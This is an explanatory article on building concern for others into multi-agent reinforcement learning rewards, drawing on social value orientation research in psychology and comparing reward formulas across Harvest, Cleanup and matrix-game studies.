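# Giving agents concern for others: social value orientation, reward sharing and fair group objectives

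## What it means for an agent to care about others' rewards

In a multi-agent system, several agents share one environment. The agents here are computer programs that observe their surroundings and act on them, and what one agent does changes the rewards the others can earn. Ordinarily each agent learns only from its own reward, but its designers can have it learn from a mixture that also counts the rewards of the agents around it. This can range from a small weight on one partner's reward to a single reward for the whole team. Such an agent "cares about others" in the narrow technical sense that a gain to a neighbour raises the number its learning algorithm maximises. The word does not imply that the program feels anything.

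The idea of caring about others' rewards comes from the study of people. In an experiment called the Dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most subjects offer between 10% and 50%. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) set out to reproduce this pattern in learning agents.

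### How agents learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number from the environment, the extrinsic reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over one run of the game (an episode). Designers commonly discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the expected value of

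r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, so a delayed benefit can count for less than a smaller immediate one. To make an agent care about others, the designer replaces each r in the discounted sum with an effective reward. The simplest version weights the others' reward by α, the prosociality weight, and the agent's own reward by 1−α.

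With several learners in one environment, the usual starting point is independent learning, in which each agent improves its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the others are learning too. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) points out that if such learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Such an equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than some other outcome that they could reach only by changing strategies together.

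It also matters whom an agent learns with. In self-play it meets copies of itself, which takes little compute but distorts the incentives, because its partners share whatever habit it learns, whether grabbing or restraint. Training in a population avoids this by drawing co-players from a pool of separately learning agents. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, kept a pool of 30 agents and drew five for each of 100 parallel copies of the game. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each episode an even chance of using self-play or population play.

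### Three small games

Concern for others is of little use in some games. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the players already share one score. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, so a player who weighed both players' rewards equally would value every result at zero. The interesting cases are what the economist Thomas Schelling called mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

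Three two-player games show the main kinds of conflict. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the player whose choice is listed first. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating means hunting and defecting means foraging.

| Own choice / partner's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 1 | 5 |
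| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken payoffs are the ones Madhushani and colleagues use. For the Stag Hunt, Peysakhovich and Lerer fix the payoff at 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and vary the payoff for hunting alone. A payoff of −3 makes hunting alone much worse than foraging.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets a higher reward by defecting whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two selfish players therefore both defect and receive 1 each, although they would have received 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

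The Stag Hunt has no such temptation. A player whose partner hunts does best to hunt too, earning 2 instead of the 1 it would get from foraging. But foraging always gives a reward of 1, while hunting alone loses 3, so with these numbers hunting has the higher expected reward only if the player is more than 80% sure its partner will hunt. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, and players who do not trust each other can stay stuck in the worse one.

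Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A player who stands firm gets 5 if the other gives way, but both get 0 if neither does. Giving way to a player who stands firm earns 2, so it is the better reply. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one player gives way and the other stands firm, and each player would rather be the one who stands firm. Either outcome gives the pair 7 in total, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation, so a designer who wants the largest total should prefer the less equal result.

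Hughes and colleagues describe two pressures to defect, greed (a player gets more by defecting on a cooperator than by cooperating too) and fear (a player gets more by joining in defection than by being the only cooperator). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, the Stag Hunt has only fear, and Chicken has only greed. In the strict sense, a social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this definition exactly. Hughes and colleagues use a wider definition that includes all three games. It requires that everyone prefer mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to being the only cooperator, and that at least one of greed and fear be present.

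### The given matrix and the effective matrix

The table lists the rewards set by the rules. In their 1978 book on interdependence between people, the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut called this the given matrix. They argued that people often act instead on an effective matrix, which lists how much the player values the same outcomes after considering the partner, the future and the relationship. The change from the given matrix to the effective matrix is called a transformation.

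Caring about a partner's reward can change which outcome an agent prefers, even when the game stays the same. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator receives 5 and the partner receives 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. A player that counts only its own reward prefers to exploit the cooperator. If it weighs both rewards equally, exploiting the cooperator is worth only 2.5 (half of 5 plus half of 0), while mutual cooperation is still worth 3, so it prefers to cooperate.

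Equal weighting is one possible transformation. Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, lists four motives from Kelley and Thibaut's work: maximising the partner's outcome, maximising the joint outcome, minimising the difference between the two outcomes, and maximising that difference in one's own favour. The same cell can have very different values under these motives.

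| What the player values | Lone defection (5 and 0) | Mutual cooperation (3 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 5 | 3 |
| Both payoffs, equally weighted | 2.5 | 3 |
| Partner's payoff only | 0 | 3 |
| A small gap between the two | −5 | 0 |
| A large lead over the partner | 5 | 0 |

A player who wants a lead defects, as a selfish player does. A player who wants only to minimize the gap between payoffs will not exploit a cooperator, but is indifferent between 3 each and 1 each, since the gap is zero in both. More concern for the other player does not always help the pair. In Chicken, two players who each value only the partner's payoff will both give way and earn 6 in total, whereas they would earn 7 if one were selfish. McKee and colleagues quote Kelley and Thibaut's more general point that when one person acts on transformed payoffs, the other is often better off acting on the given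 ones.

In research on people, the effective matrix is hard to pin down. Rusbult, Verette and colleagues (1991) explain in *Accommodation Processes in Close Relationships* that in a laboratory game with points or cash, researchers can read any departure from self-interest as a transformation, but the outcomes of a marriage do not come in points. Borden doubted whether the distinction between given and effective matrices describes a process that people go through, or is only a convenient way of thinking about them. Neither problem applies to a program, because its designer knows the extrinsic reward and writes the transformation. However, the behaviour an agent learns can differ from the preference its designer wrote. McKee and colleagues gave agents target shares of reward for themselves and for others, and found that the agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

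### Harvest and Cleanup

In a matrix game a player cooperates by making one choice, but much of the evidence on learning agents comes from games where cooperation requires a pattern of behavior over hundreds of steps, especially two that Hughes and colleagues described in 2018. In both, five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. An agent can also fire a fining beam, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

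Harvest is a commons, a shared stock that its users can exhaust. An apple's chance of growing back at each step depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. It is 5% with three or more, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Thinning a cluster can therefore raise the average wait for a new apple from 20 steps to 200, and stripping it ends regrowth there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that takes the last apple gets a reward of 1 at once. If five agents would have shared the later harvest evenly, that agent bears only a fifth of the group's loss. Concern for others is a way to make it count the other four fifths. McKee and colleagues use a variant, HarvestPatch, which separates the apples into distinct patches, making it easy to see when an agent eats the last apple in one.

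Cleanup is a public goods game, in which an individual must give up reward to provide something everyone benefits from. Apples grow in an orchard, but only if a river some distance away is clean enough. Waste appears in the river with a probability of one half at each step. Apples grow more slowly as it builds up, and they stop growing when it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts at that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and the cleaner has to leave the orchard while the others eat. In groups that did well, Hughes and colleagues saw two of the five agents consistently do the cleaning. This increases the group's total reward but raises the question of what the two cleaners gain from it.

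Games of this size have too many strategies to list, so Hughes and colleagues tested by experiment whether Harvest and Cleanup were social dilemmas. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperators by barring them from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made some agents free-riders by removing their ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. They then compared what a cooperator and a defector earned as the number of cooperators changed. Both games qualified as social dilemmas, at least for the policies that training produced. Agents without any social preference do fall into such dilemmas. In the experiments of McKee and colleagues, selfish populations finished with a collective return (the sum of all agents' extrinsic returns) of about 588 in HarvestPatch and about −10 in Cleanup, where almost no apples grew and agents lost a little reward to fines. A group can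 have a high collective return but a very uneven split, so researchers often also report equality, calculated as one minus the Gini coefficient, where a score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

Scores from different papers do not line up, because researchers keep changing the rules:

- *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games, sets the Harvest regrowth chances at 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%, well below the original ones, and keeps its river clean for the first 50 steps.
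- *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) puts seven agents in each game.
- *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), on policies that language models write, charges 1 for every use of the cleaning beam, where the 2018 version charges nothing.

The penalty for cleaning probably matters most for agents with social preferences, since an agent with a given amount of concern should clean less when it loses as much reward per shot as it gains from an apple. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) also hides some of the rules. In its version of Harvest, rewards and regrowth depend on an apple's colour and ripeness in ways that change between episodes, and the agents must work out how. Caring about the others does not help an agent there until it has learned which of its actions hurt them.

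Designing an agent that cares about others' rewards involves several decisions, and the research follows roughly the same order. Designers can borrow the scale psychologists use to measure how much people value others' outcomes, and write a position on that scale into the agent's reward. They then have to decide how strong the concern should be. If it is too weak, the social dilemma remains, and if it is too strong, a selfish co-player can exploit the agent. In a population, they must also choose whether to give all agents the same preference or a mixture. They then test the trained agents with partners from outside the training pool, some of them selfish. Finally, they have to decide what the agents should jointly maximise, since in a game like Chicken the largest total reward is split unequally.

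## Measuring social value orientation in people

A player's choices in an ordinary game don't clearly show how much she cares about her partner. Someone who defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may want the highest payoff, may want to beat the partner, or may only expect the partner to defect. Psychologists avoid this problem by removing the partner's move. They ask a respondent to choose among options that each give one amount of points or money to her and another to an anonymous stranger. As in the Dictator game, the stranger has no say, so fear of what the stranger might do cannot affect the choice. The amount the respondent gives up to raise or lower the stranger's payoff shows how much that payoff matters to her.

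Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors*, trace this research to the psychologists Messick and McClintock, who in 1968 found three common motives in two-person games. Prosocial people want a high joint outcome and a small gap between the payoffs, individualists want the most for themselves whatever the other gets, and competitors want the largest lead over the other. In 1973, Griesinger and Livingston represented such motives as directions on a graph, with the respondent's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. Each motive is the direction in which the respondent would like to move. An individualist wants to move straight to the right, at 0°. A respondent at 45° values both payoffs equally, one at 90° values only the other's, and one at −45° wants more for herself and less for the other. The three motives are therefore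 regions of a continuous scale, and two prosocial people can differ in how prosocial they are.

### The Ring and Triple-Dominance measures

Wim Liebrand's Ring Measure, published in 1984, has 24 items. In each, the respondent chooses between two allocations of points to herself and another person. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) gives a sample item in which she chooses between 100 points for herself and 80 for the other person, or 60 for herself and nothing for the other. Her 24 answers yield an angle in the plane whose axes are her own payoff and the other person's.

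The Triple-Dominance Measure, which Paul Van Lange and colleagues published in 1997, has nine items with three options each. These are the options in one of them, with the totals and leads worked out:

| Option | Self | Other | Total | Lead over the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |
| Individualistic | 540 | 280 | 820 | 260 |
| Competitive | 480 | 80 | 560 | 400 |

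Each option beats the other two on one motive, which gives the test its name. Researchers assign a respondent to a category if at least six of her nine choices fit it. Someone who makes five prosocial and four individualistic choices is left unclassified, although she may really prefer something in between. Liu and colleagues analysed answers from 8,021 people from 31 countries and regions, and 16.8% were unclassified. The test also cannot distinguish a respondent who wants the largest total from one who wants equal shares, because the prosocial option offers both.

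### Scoring the Slider Measure

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced the Slider Measure, a short test that gives a continuous score. The test is based on four splits that represent the ideal types: 100 for self and 50 for the other (individualistic), 85 and 85 (prosocial), 50 and 100 (altruistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive). When the splits are plotted as points, six straight lines join them in pairs, and each line is one item. For each item, the respondent marks the split she likes best along the line.

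| Item | End that is worse for the other (self / other) | End that is better for the other (self / other) | Weight at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 / 15 | 85 / 85 | 0 |
| 2 | 85 / 15 | 100 / 50 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 85 / 85 | 50 / 100 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 85 / 15 | 50 / 100 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 100 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 1 |
| 6 | 100 / 50 | 85 / 85 | 0.43 |

To score the answers, the researcher takes the mean of the six amounts the respondent gave herself and the mean of the six amounts she gave the other person, subtracts 50 from each, and computes

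SVO = arctan( (mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50) )

The subtraction moves the origin to (50, 50), the centre of the circle on which the four ideal splits lie. Without it, a selfish respondent who averaged 92.5 for herself and 50 for the other person would score about 28° instead of 0°.

If a respondent averages 85 for herself and 65 for the other person, subtracting 50 from each leaves 35 and 15. The arctangent of 15/35 gives her an angle of 23.2°. Researchers who want a category use the boundaries that Murphy and colleagues set: competitive below −12.04°, individualistic from there to 22.45°, prosocial up to 57.15°, and altruistic above that. This respondent counts as prosocial, but if she had given the other person four points fewer over the whole test, she would have scored 22.3° and counted as individualistic. Murphy and colleagues advise using the categories only for comparison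 with older studies.

The boundaries look arbitrary until one works out what consistent respondents would score. Suppose a respondent values each split at her own points plus w times the other person's points. She will then go to one end of every line, and the last column of the table above gives the value of w at which she switches from the left-hand split to the right-hand one. Her score depends only on how many lines she has switched on:

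| Weight w on the other's payoff | Mean to self | Mean to other | Slider angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.43 | 90 | 38.3 | −16.26° |
| −0.43 to 0 | 92.5 | 44.2 | −7.82° |
| 0 to 0.41 | 92.5 | 55.8 | 7.82° |
| 0.43 to 1 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 37.09° |
| 1 to 2.33 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 52.91° |
| Above 2.33 | 70 | 86.7 | 61.39° |

A perfect individualist, with w exactly 0, is indifferent along item 1, which always pays her 85, so her score can fall anywhere between −7.82° and 7.82°. Someone who wants the largest total, with w equal to 1, is likewise indifferent along item 5 and can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues put each boundary halfway between neighbouring types, at −12.04° (between −16.26° and −7.82°), 22.45° (between 7.82° and 37.09°) and 57.15° (between 52.91° and 61.39°). On the full circle, altruism would sit at 90° and competition at −45°, but the Slider's six lines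 cover only part of it. No option pays the respondent less than 50, and three of the items always pay her at least 85, so even a perfect altruist averages 70 for herself and scores 61.39°.

Human Slider scores don't translate directly into reward angles for agents, because different weights can produce the same Slider angle. Weights of 0.1 and 0.4 both give 7.82°, and every weight between 0.43 and 1 gives 37.09°. The angle that designers write into an agent's reward sets the weights directly. An agent with a reward angle of 20° would score 7.82° on the Slider.

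### Equal shares or the largest total

The six primary items cannot separate prosocial respondents who want equality from those who want the largest total. Someone who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48°, inside the range for someone who always picks the largest total. Murphy and colleagues added nine secondary items to distinguish the two. Each offers a range of splits that includes an equal one. One item runs from 100 for self and 50 for the other to 70 for self and 100 for the other. A respondent who wants equality chooses about 81 each, for a total of about 162, while one who wants the largest total chooses 70 for self and 100 for the other, for a total of 170.

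The researcher then measures the average distance of the respondent's marks from the equal splits and from the splits with the largest total. Dividing the distance from equality by the sum of the two distances gives an index that is 0 for a pure equality-seeker and 1 for a pure maximiser of the total. Among 79 consistently prosocial respondents, the most common pattern was pure maximising, at 29%, but the rest varied widely. Murphy and colleagues count 54% as closer to equality and 45% as closer to the largest total. They also report a median index of 0.571, which would put most people closer to the largest total, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, both motives were common, so in games like Chicken, prosocial people would disagree on whether to aim for the largest total or for equal shares.

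### How people score

To validate the Slider, Murphy and colleagues gave 56 students at a European university the Slider, the Ring and the Triple-Dominance Measure in three sessions a week apart. In each session they chose four students by lottery and paid each of them for one decision, on average 81.70 Swiss francs. Averaged over the three instruments, about 59% of the students were prosocial, 35% were individualistic, 3% to 4% were competitive, and about as many were unclassifiable.

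Larger samples look similar. On the Slider, 55.8% of the people in Liu and colleagues' dataset were prosocial and 41.6% individualistic. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) found a mean of 28.4° and a standard deviation of 13° among 495 people from a panel that represents the Dutch population. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) report a mean of 23.9° for an American online sample. Neither mean describes a typical person, because both samples have two peaks, one near 8° or 10° and one near 35°. These peaks are close to two of the scores that a person with fixed weights would get.

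Altruists rarely appear on the Slider; Frei and colleagues found one, in one of their six waves. The question format seems to matter. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, offered 148 people a single choice among the four ideal splits, and 5.4% chose the altruistic one. Another 73.6% chose 85 each, well above the share of prosocials found with longer tests.

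### Whether the score is stable

In the 2011 validation, Slider scores taken one week apart correlated at 0.915, while Ring Measure scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.599. The Slider also put 89% of people in the same category both times, against 68% for the Ring and 70% for the Triple-Dominance Measure. But the Slider's results came from 46 people, and later studies have mostly found lower correlations. According to De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, Höglinger and Wehrli found a correlation of 0.79 over one week among 872 people, and Ackermann and Murphy found only 0.72 after about an hour. In a study by Reyna and colleagues, the correlation was 0.75 when the choices were hypothetical and 0.35 when they were for money. The paid group had 62 people, so the low figure may be partly chance, but it is a concern because the test's appeal lies in its use of real stakes.

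Scores correlate less as the gap between tests grows, but the decline is slow. In the Dutch panel, where people took an unpaid version every month for six months, scores from neighbouring months correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, and scores from the first and last months at 0.66. Frei and colleagues ran the longest study, from 2015 to 2019, starting with 1,009 people, of whom 397 remained at the end. The rank correlation, which measures how well people kept their place in the order from most selfish to most prosocial, was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four.

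Answers to the Slider are far more stable over time than choices in a single game. The same people's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma correlated at only 0.33 over two years, and their gifts in a Dictator game at 0.45. Personality questionnaires are more stable than the Slider, with a ten-question version of the standard Big Five test giving correlations of 0.74 to 0.87 over intervals of up to three and a half years. On the Slider line that sets altruism against competition, answers correlated at 0.55 over four years, but on the line between the prosocial and altruistic splits they correlated at only 0.24. People seem to be fairly consistent in whether they consider the other person at all, but much less consistent in how much they will give up for them.

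### Random answers and missing competitors

*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) confirmed that the Slider was the most reliable of the three instruments on a retest, but found that it classified the vast majority of random answers as prosocial or individualistic. This happens because random answers scatter around the result of leaving every slider in the middle. Someone who does that gives herself about 80 and the other person about 63, which comes to an angle of roughly 23°, less than a degree from the boundary between individualists and prosocials. Careless respondents therefore inflate the two groups that researchers expect to be large.

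Researchers can detect careless respondents in two ways. Murphy and colleagues check whether choices are transitive, meaning that a respondent who prefers the prosocial split to the individualistic one, and the individualistic to the competitive, also prefers the prosocial to the competitive. In their validation, 98% of people passed, while only 55% of the same people answered consistently on the Ring. Bakker and Dijkstra suggest also checking the distance between the respondent's average split and the centre of the circle. Consistent types lie a little over 40 points from the centre, while a respondent who leaves every slider in the middle lies only about 33 points away, under the cut-off of 35. A respondent who averages 85 and 65 has nearly the same angle as the careless one but lies 38 points away, so they would be kept. Using both checks, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues dropped about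 14% of their 2,176 responses.

The Slider also finds few competitors. In the sample Liu and colleagues studied, 2.7% of people were competitive on the Slider, compared with 13.7% of those the Triple-Dominance Measure could classify. The two instruments agreed on a person's category 69.6% of the time, and the difference in competitors accounted for over a third of the disagreements. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the Slider's items. An individualist and a competitor want the same split on four of the six items, so only items 1 and 2 can distinguish them. On item 1, respondents can cut the other person's points from 85 to 15 without losing any of their own. On item 2, they can cut the other person's points from 50 to 15 by giving up 15 of their own. Someone who makes the first cut but not the second scores −7.82° and counts as an individualist.

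Harming the other person also requires a smaller sacrifice on the Triple-Dominance Measure. In the item tabulated above, a competitor gives up 60 points to take 200 from the other, or 0.3 per point taken, compared with 0.43 in item 2 of the Slider. This difference may partly explain why the Triple-Dominance Measure finds a larger share of competitors. Liu and colleagues also suggest that seeing a competitive option in every item may prompt people to compete, in which case the Triple-Dominance figure would be too high.

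The distinction matters because competitors behave differently from individualists. Competitors expected fewer strangers to return a lost wallet, and were less likely to leave the next person a choice when picking, for example, one of several apples. In older experiments that Liu and colleagues review, individualists learned to cooperate with a partner who copied their last move, because cooperating earned them more. Competitors did not, because they could not get ahead of a partner who copied them. The Slider is likely to underestimate how many people would resist cooperating even when it benefits them.

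### What the score predicts

Murphy and colleagues had another 100 people take the Slider and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, for money, with an anonymous partner. The angle correlated with cooperation at 0.239, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in who cooperated. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) pooled 82 studies and found a similar correlation of 0.30. The correlation was 0.39 when participants played without money at stake and 0.23 when they played for money, so the link between stated concern for others and cooperation was weaker when cooperating cost money. It was also higher in games where people contribute to a common pool (0.29) than in games where they take from one (0.22).

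Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.317 between social value orientation and cooperation across 39 studies with 5,521 participants, though many of these studies also appear in the earlier pool. Prosocial people expect more cooperation from others than individualists and competitors do, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. People who expect cooperation also cooperate far more often, with a correlation of 0.626, about twice that for orientation. In a statistical model linking orientation, expectations and cooperation, 0.121 of the 0.317, a little over a third, went through expectations, and 0.196 remained as a direct effect.

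Both prosocial and selfish people are more likely to cooperate when they expect their partner to. In the ten studies that allowed a comparison, expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.684 among prosocial people and 0.581 among selfish people, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results do not support the theory Pruitt and Kimmel put forward in 1977, which held that a person cooperates only when she both wants a good joint outcome and expects the partner to cooperate. Under that theory, expectations should matter only for prosocial people, because selfish people would exploit a cooperative partner.

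These findings are all correlational, and causation could run the other way, with people who have decided to defect telling themselves that their partner would have done the same. Pletzer and colleagues respond by citing an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, in which the link was equally strong whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. That counts against excuses made up afterwards, but people could still settle on a choice early and adjust their beliefs to fit it before anyone asks.

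Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) examine social value orientation alongside other traits in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*. They argue that a trait can affect behaviour only in situations that allow people to express it, and they name four features of a game that do so: the chance to exploit someone, the chance to reciprocate, a conflict between short-term and long-term interests, and uncertainty about what the other person will do. Correlations between the traits they examined and prosocial behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26, so no trait was a strong predictor. According to Liu and colleagues, social value orientation predicted behaviour better in games that allow exploitation. This makes sense, because the tests of orientation measure whether respondents will gain at a stranger's expense.

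A person's score depends partly on the recipient being a stranger. Ackermann and colleagues report that Sawyer found in 1966 that people's choices changed dramatically depending on whether the recipient was a friend, an unknown person or an antagonist. They propose treating the score towards an anonymous stranger as a baseline, and defining reciprocity as the change in a person's orientation after learning something about the partner. They first gave 148 people the full Slider with no information about the recipient, then had them respond to real choices that other participants had made. Those earlier participants had not known that anyone would see their choices, so they could not have been generous merely to win a favour in return. A single angle doesn't capture changes in orientation towards different partners, which may help explain why it correlates only modestly with behaviour in games,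 where people do form a view of their partner.

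## Writing concern for others into an agent's reward

Where a psychologist measures a person's concern for others, the designer of an agent chooses it and writes it into the effective reward. Researchers mostly use three formulas. In all of them, r is the agent's own extrinsic reward at one time step and r′ is the mean reward of the other agents:

- linear weight: (1−α)r + αr′
- angle form: r·cosθ + r′·sinθ
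- reward-angle penalty: r − w·|θ_target − arctan(r′/r)|, where w sets the size of the penalty

The linear weight and the angle form express the same preference, but the penalty expresses a different one. Papers call both the angle form and the penalty "social value orientation", so a "45° agent" can have different preferences in different papers.

### Converting between α and θ

Peysakhovich and Lerer used the linear weight and Madhushani and colleagues the angle form. Under either one, an agent's choices depend on the weight on r′ divided by the weight on r. That ratio is α/(1−α) in the linear form and sinθ/cosθ, which is tanθ, in the angle form. The two therefore express the same preference when

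tanθ = α/(1−α)

or, solved for α, when α = sinθ/(sinθ + cosθ). The angle form then equals the linear form multiplied by cosθ + sinθ, a factor that runs from 1 at 0° and 90° to 1.41 at 45°. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

| α | θ | Own reward the agent would give up to raise r′ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.25 | 18.4° | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 1 |
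| 0.8 | 76.0° | 4 |
| 1 | 90° | any amount |

Some papers use other parameters. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives the agent's own reward and the others' reward separate weights, and the angle can be recovered from their ratio. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses s = 1−α, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps.

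The meaning of these numbers depends on group size. Because r′ is a mean, an extra point for one neighbour in a group of five raises r′ by only a quarter of a point. An agent at 45° in that group therefore values one point of its own as much as four points for a single neighbour. To weight every member of a group of n equally, including itself, an agent needs tanθ = n−1, which gives 45° for a pair, 76° for five agents and 80.5° for seven. This equal weighting is the team reward, which *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* places at s = 1/n. *SocialJax* avoids the problem by reporting how much a co-player's point is worth relative to the agent's own. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to α = 0.33 in a pair and α = 0.75 in a group of seven.

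Peysakhovich and Lerer kept α at or below 0.5 in their experiments. An agent with α = 0.8 and one partner would give up almost four points so that its partner gains one, which lowers the pair's total reward. At α = 0.5 or less, it accepts a loss only if the partner gains at least as much. By the same reasoning, the limit for a group of five is 0.8 when r′ is the mean reward of the other four.

### The reward-angle penalty

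McKee and colleagues designed the penalty around a target. The arctangent of r′/r is the reward angle that the agent observes, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between that angle and its target. Suppose an agent gets 1 while the others average 3, and then the others' average rises to 6:

| Others' mean reward | Linear weight, α = 0.5 | Angle form, θ = 45° | Penalty, target 45°, w = 0.2 |
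|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 0.907 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.95 | 0.876 |

The linear and angle agents gain when the others do better. The penalty agent loses because the observed angle moves further from its target, from 71.6° to 80.5°. The last column assumes angles in radians. In degrees the penalty would be 57 times as large and the two values would be −4.3 and −6.1, so anyone reusing a published w has to know whether it was set for radians or degrees.

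Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) note in *Fairness over Equality* that a 45° target creates an incentive to earn the same as the rest of the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this incentive differs from the one equal weighting creates. The last two columns below apply the formulas to the payoffs given earlier, with a much larger w of 4.

| Own choice / partner's choice | Given payoff | Linear weight, α = 0.5 | Penalty, target 45°, w = 4 |
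|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 2.5 | −3.14 |
| Defect / cooperate | 5 | 2.5 | 1.86 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. With the penalty, the agent does best by matching its partner, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium and the game becomes a Stag Hunt.

Multiplying all rewards by the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged, so it is the same for rewards of 1 and 3 as for 10 and 30. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, w must exceed about 2.55 before the agent stops exploiting a cooperator. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, w would have to exceed 25.5, whereas the required α would not change. A w of 0.2 has more effect in the grid games than this suggests, because the agent receives the penalty at every step but eats an apple only at some of them. An agent that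 stays 45° away from its target loses 0.157 per step, or 157 over a 1,000-step episode. By comparison, agents in the HarvestPatch populations that McKee and colleagues trained at 0° collected a reward of about 118 on average.

A "90°" agent also keeps its full own reward. With α = 1 in the linear form, eating an apple is worth nothing to the agent that eats it. Under the penalty form, it is still worth 1, minus any penalty for moving away from the agent's target. The agent is therefore a selfish learner penalised for getting more than its neighbours, which is quite different from what psychologists mean by an altruist.

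The "0°" agent is selfish in the linear and angle forms, but under the penalty it is mildly competitive, because its effective reward falls as the others earn more. With w = 0.2, an agent earning 1 has an effective reward of 1 if the others earn nothing, 0.750 if they average 3 and 0.719 if they average 6.

Results in *SocialJax* fit this. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins reduces that player's reward, its 0° agents reached a return of 11.8, while agents trained only on their own reward reached 39. The returns were 5.9 and 232 in Mushrooms, where some mushrooms reward only the other players, and 210 and 446 in Coop Mining, where players must mine gold together. In the Harvest games, the 0° agents did slightly better (80 and 67 in the open version). The comparison is only suggestive because these are separate sets of runs. Still, a 0° population trained with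 the penalty is probably not a safe substitute for a selfish one.

### Mean or sum of the others' rewards

For groups of more than two, Peysakhovich and Lerer considered combining the agent's reward with either the average or the sum of everyone's rewards. They chose the average, because with many agents the sum makes an agent ignore its own reward. Suppose α = 0.5, the agent earns 1, and four others earn 3 each. Using the sum of the others' rewards gives an effective reward of 6.5, of which only 0.5 comes from the agent's own reward.

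Including the agent in the group average also shifts the preference toward its own reward. In a group of five with α = 0.5, the agent's reward has a total weight of 0.6 and the others' rewards share 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of 33.7° instead of 45°.

The mean gives each neighbour less weight as the group grows. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, saw this effect when they put the others' average outcome into the policy update (the step that sets how strongly to reinforce each action) instead of the reward. Those agents fell further behind as groups grew. Agents with the social term in the reward did not, but the researchers tuned the weights separately for each group size, which may have hidden some of the dilution. A mean also hides how the others' rewards are spread. The value of r′ is the same whether four neighbours earn 3 each or one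 earns 12 and the other three earn nothing, so none of the three formulas distinguishes these cases.

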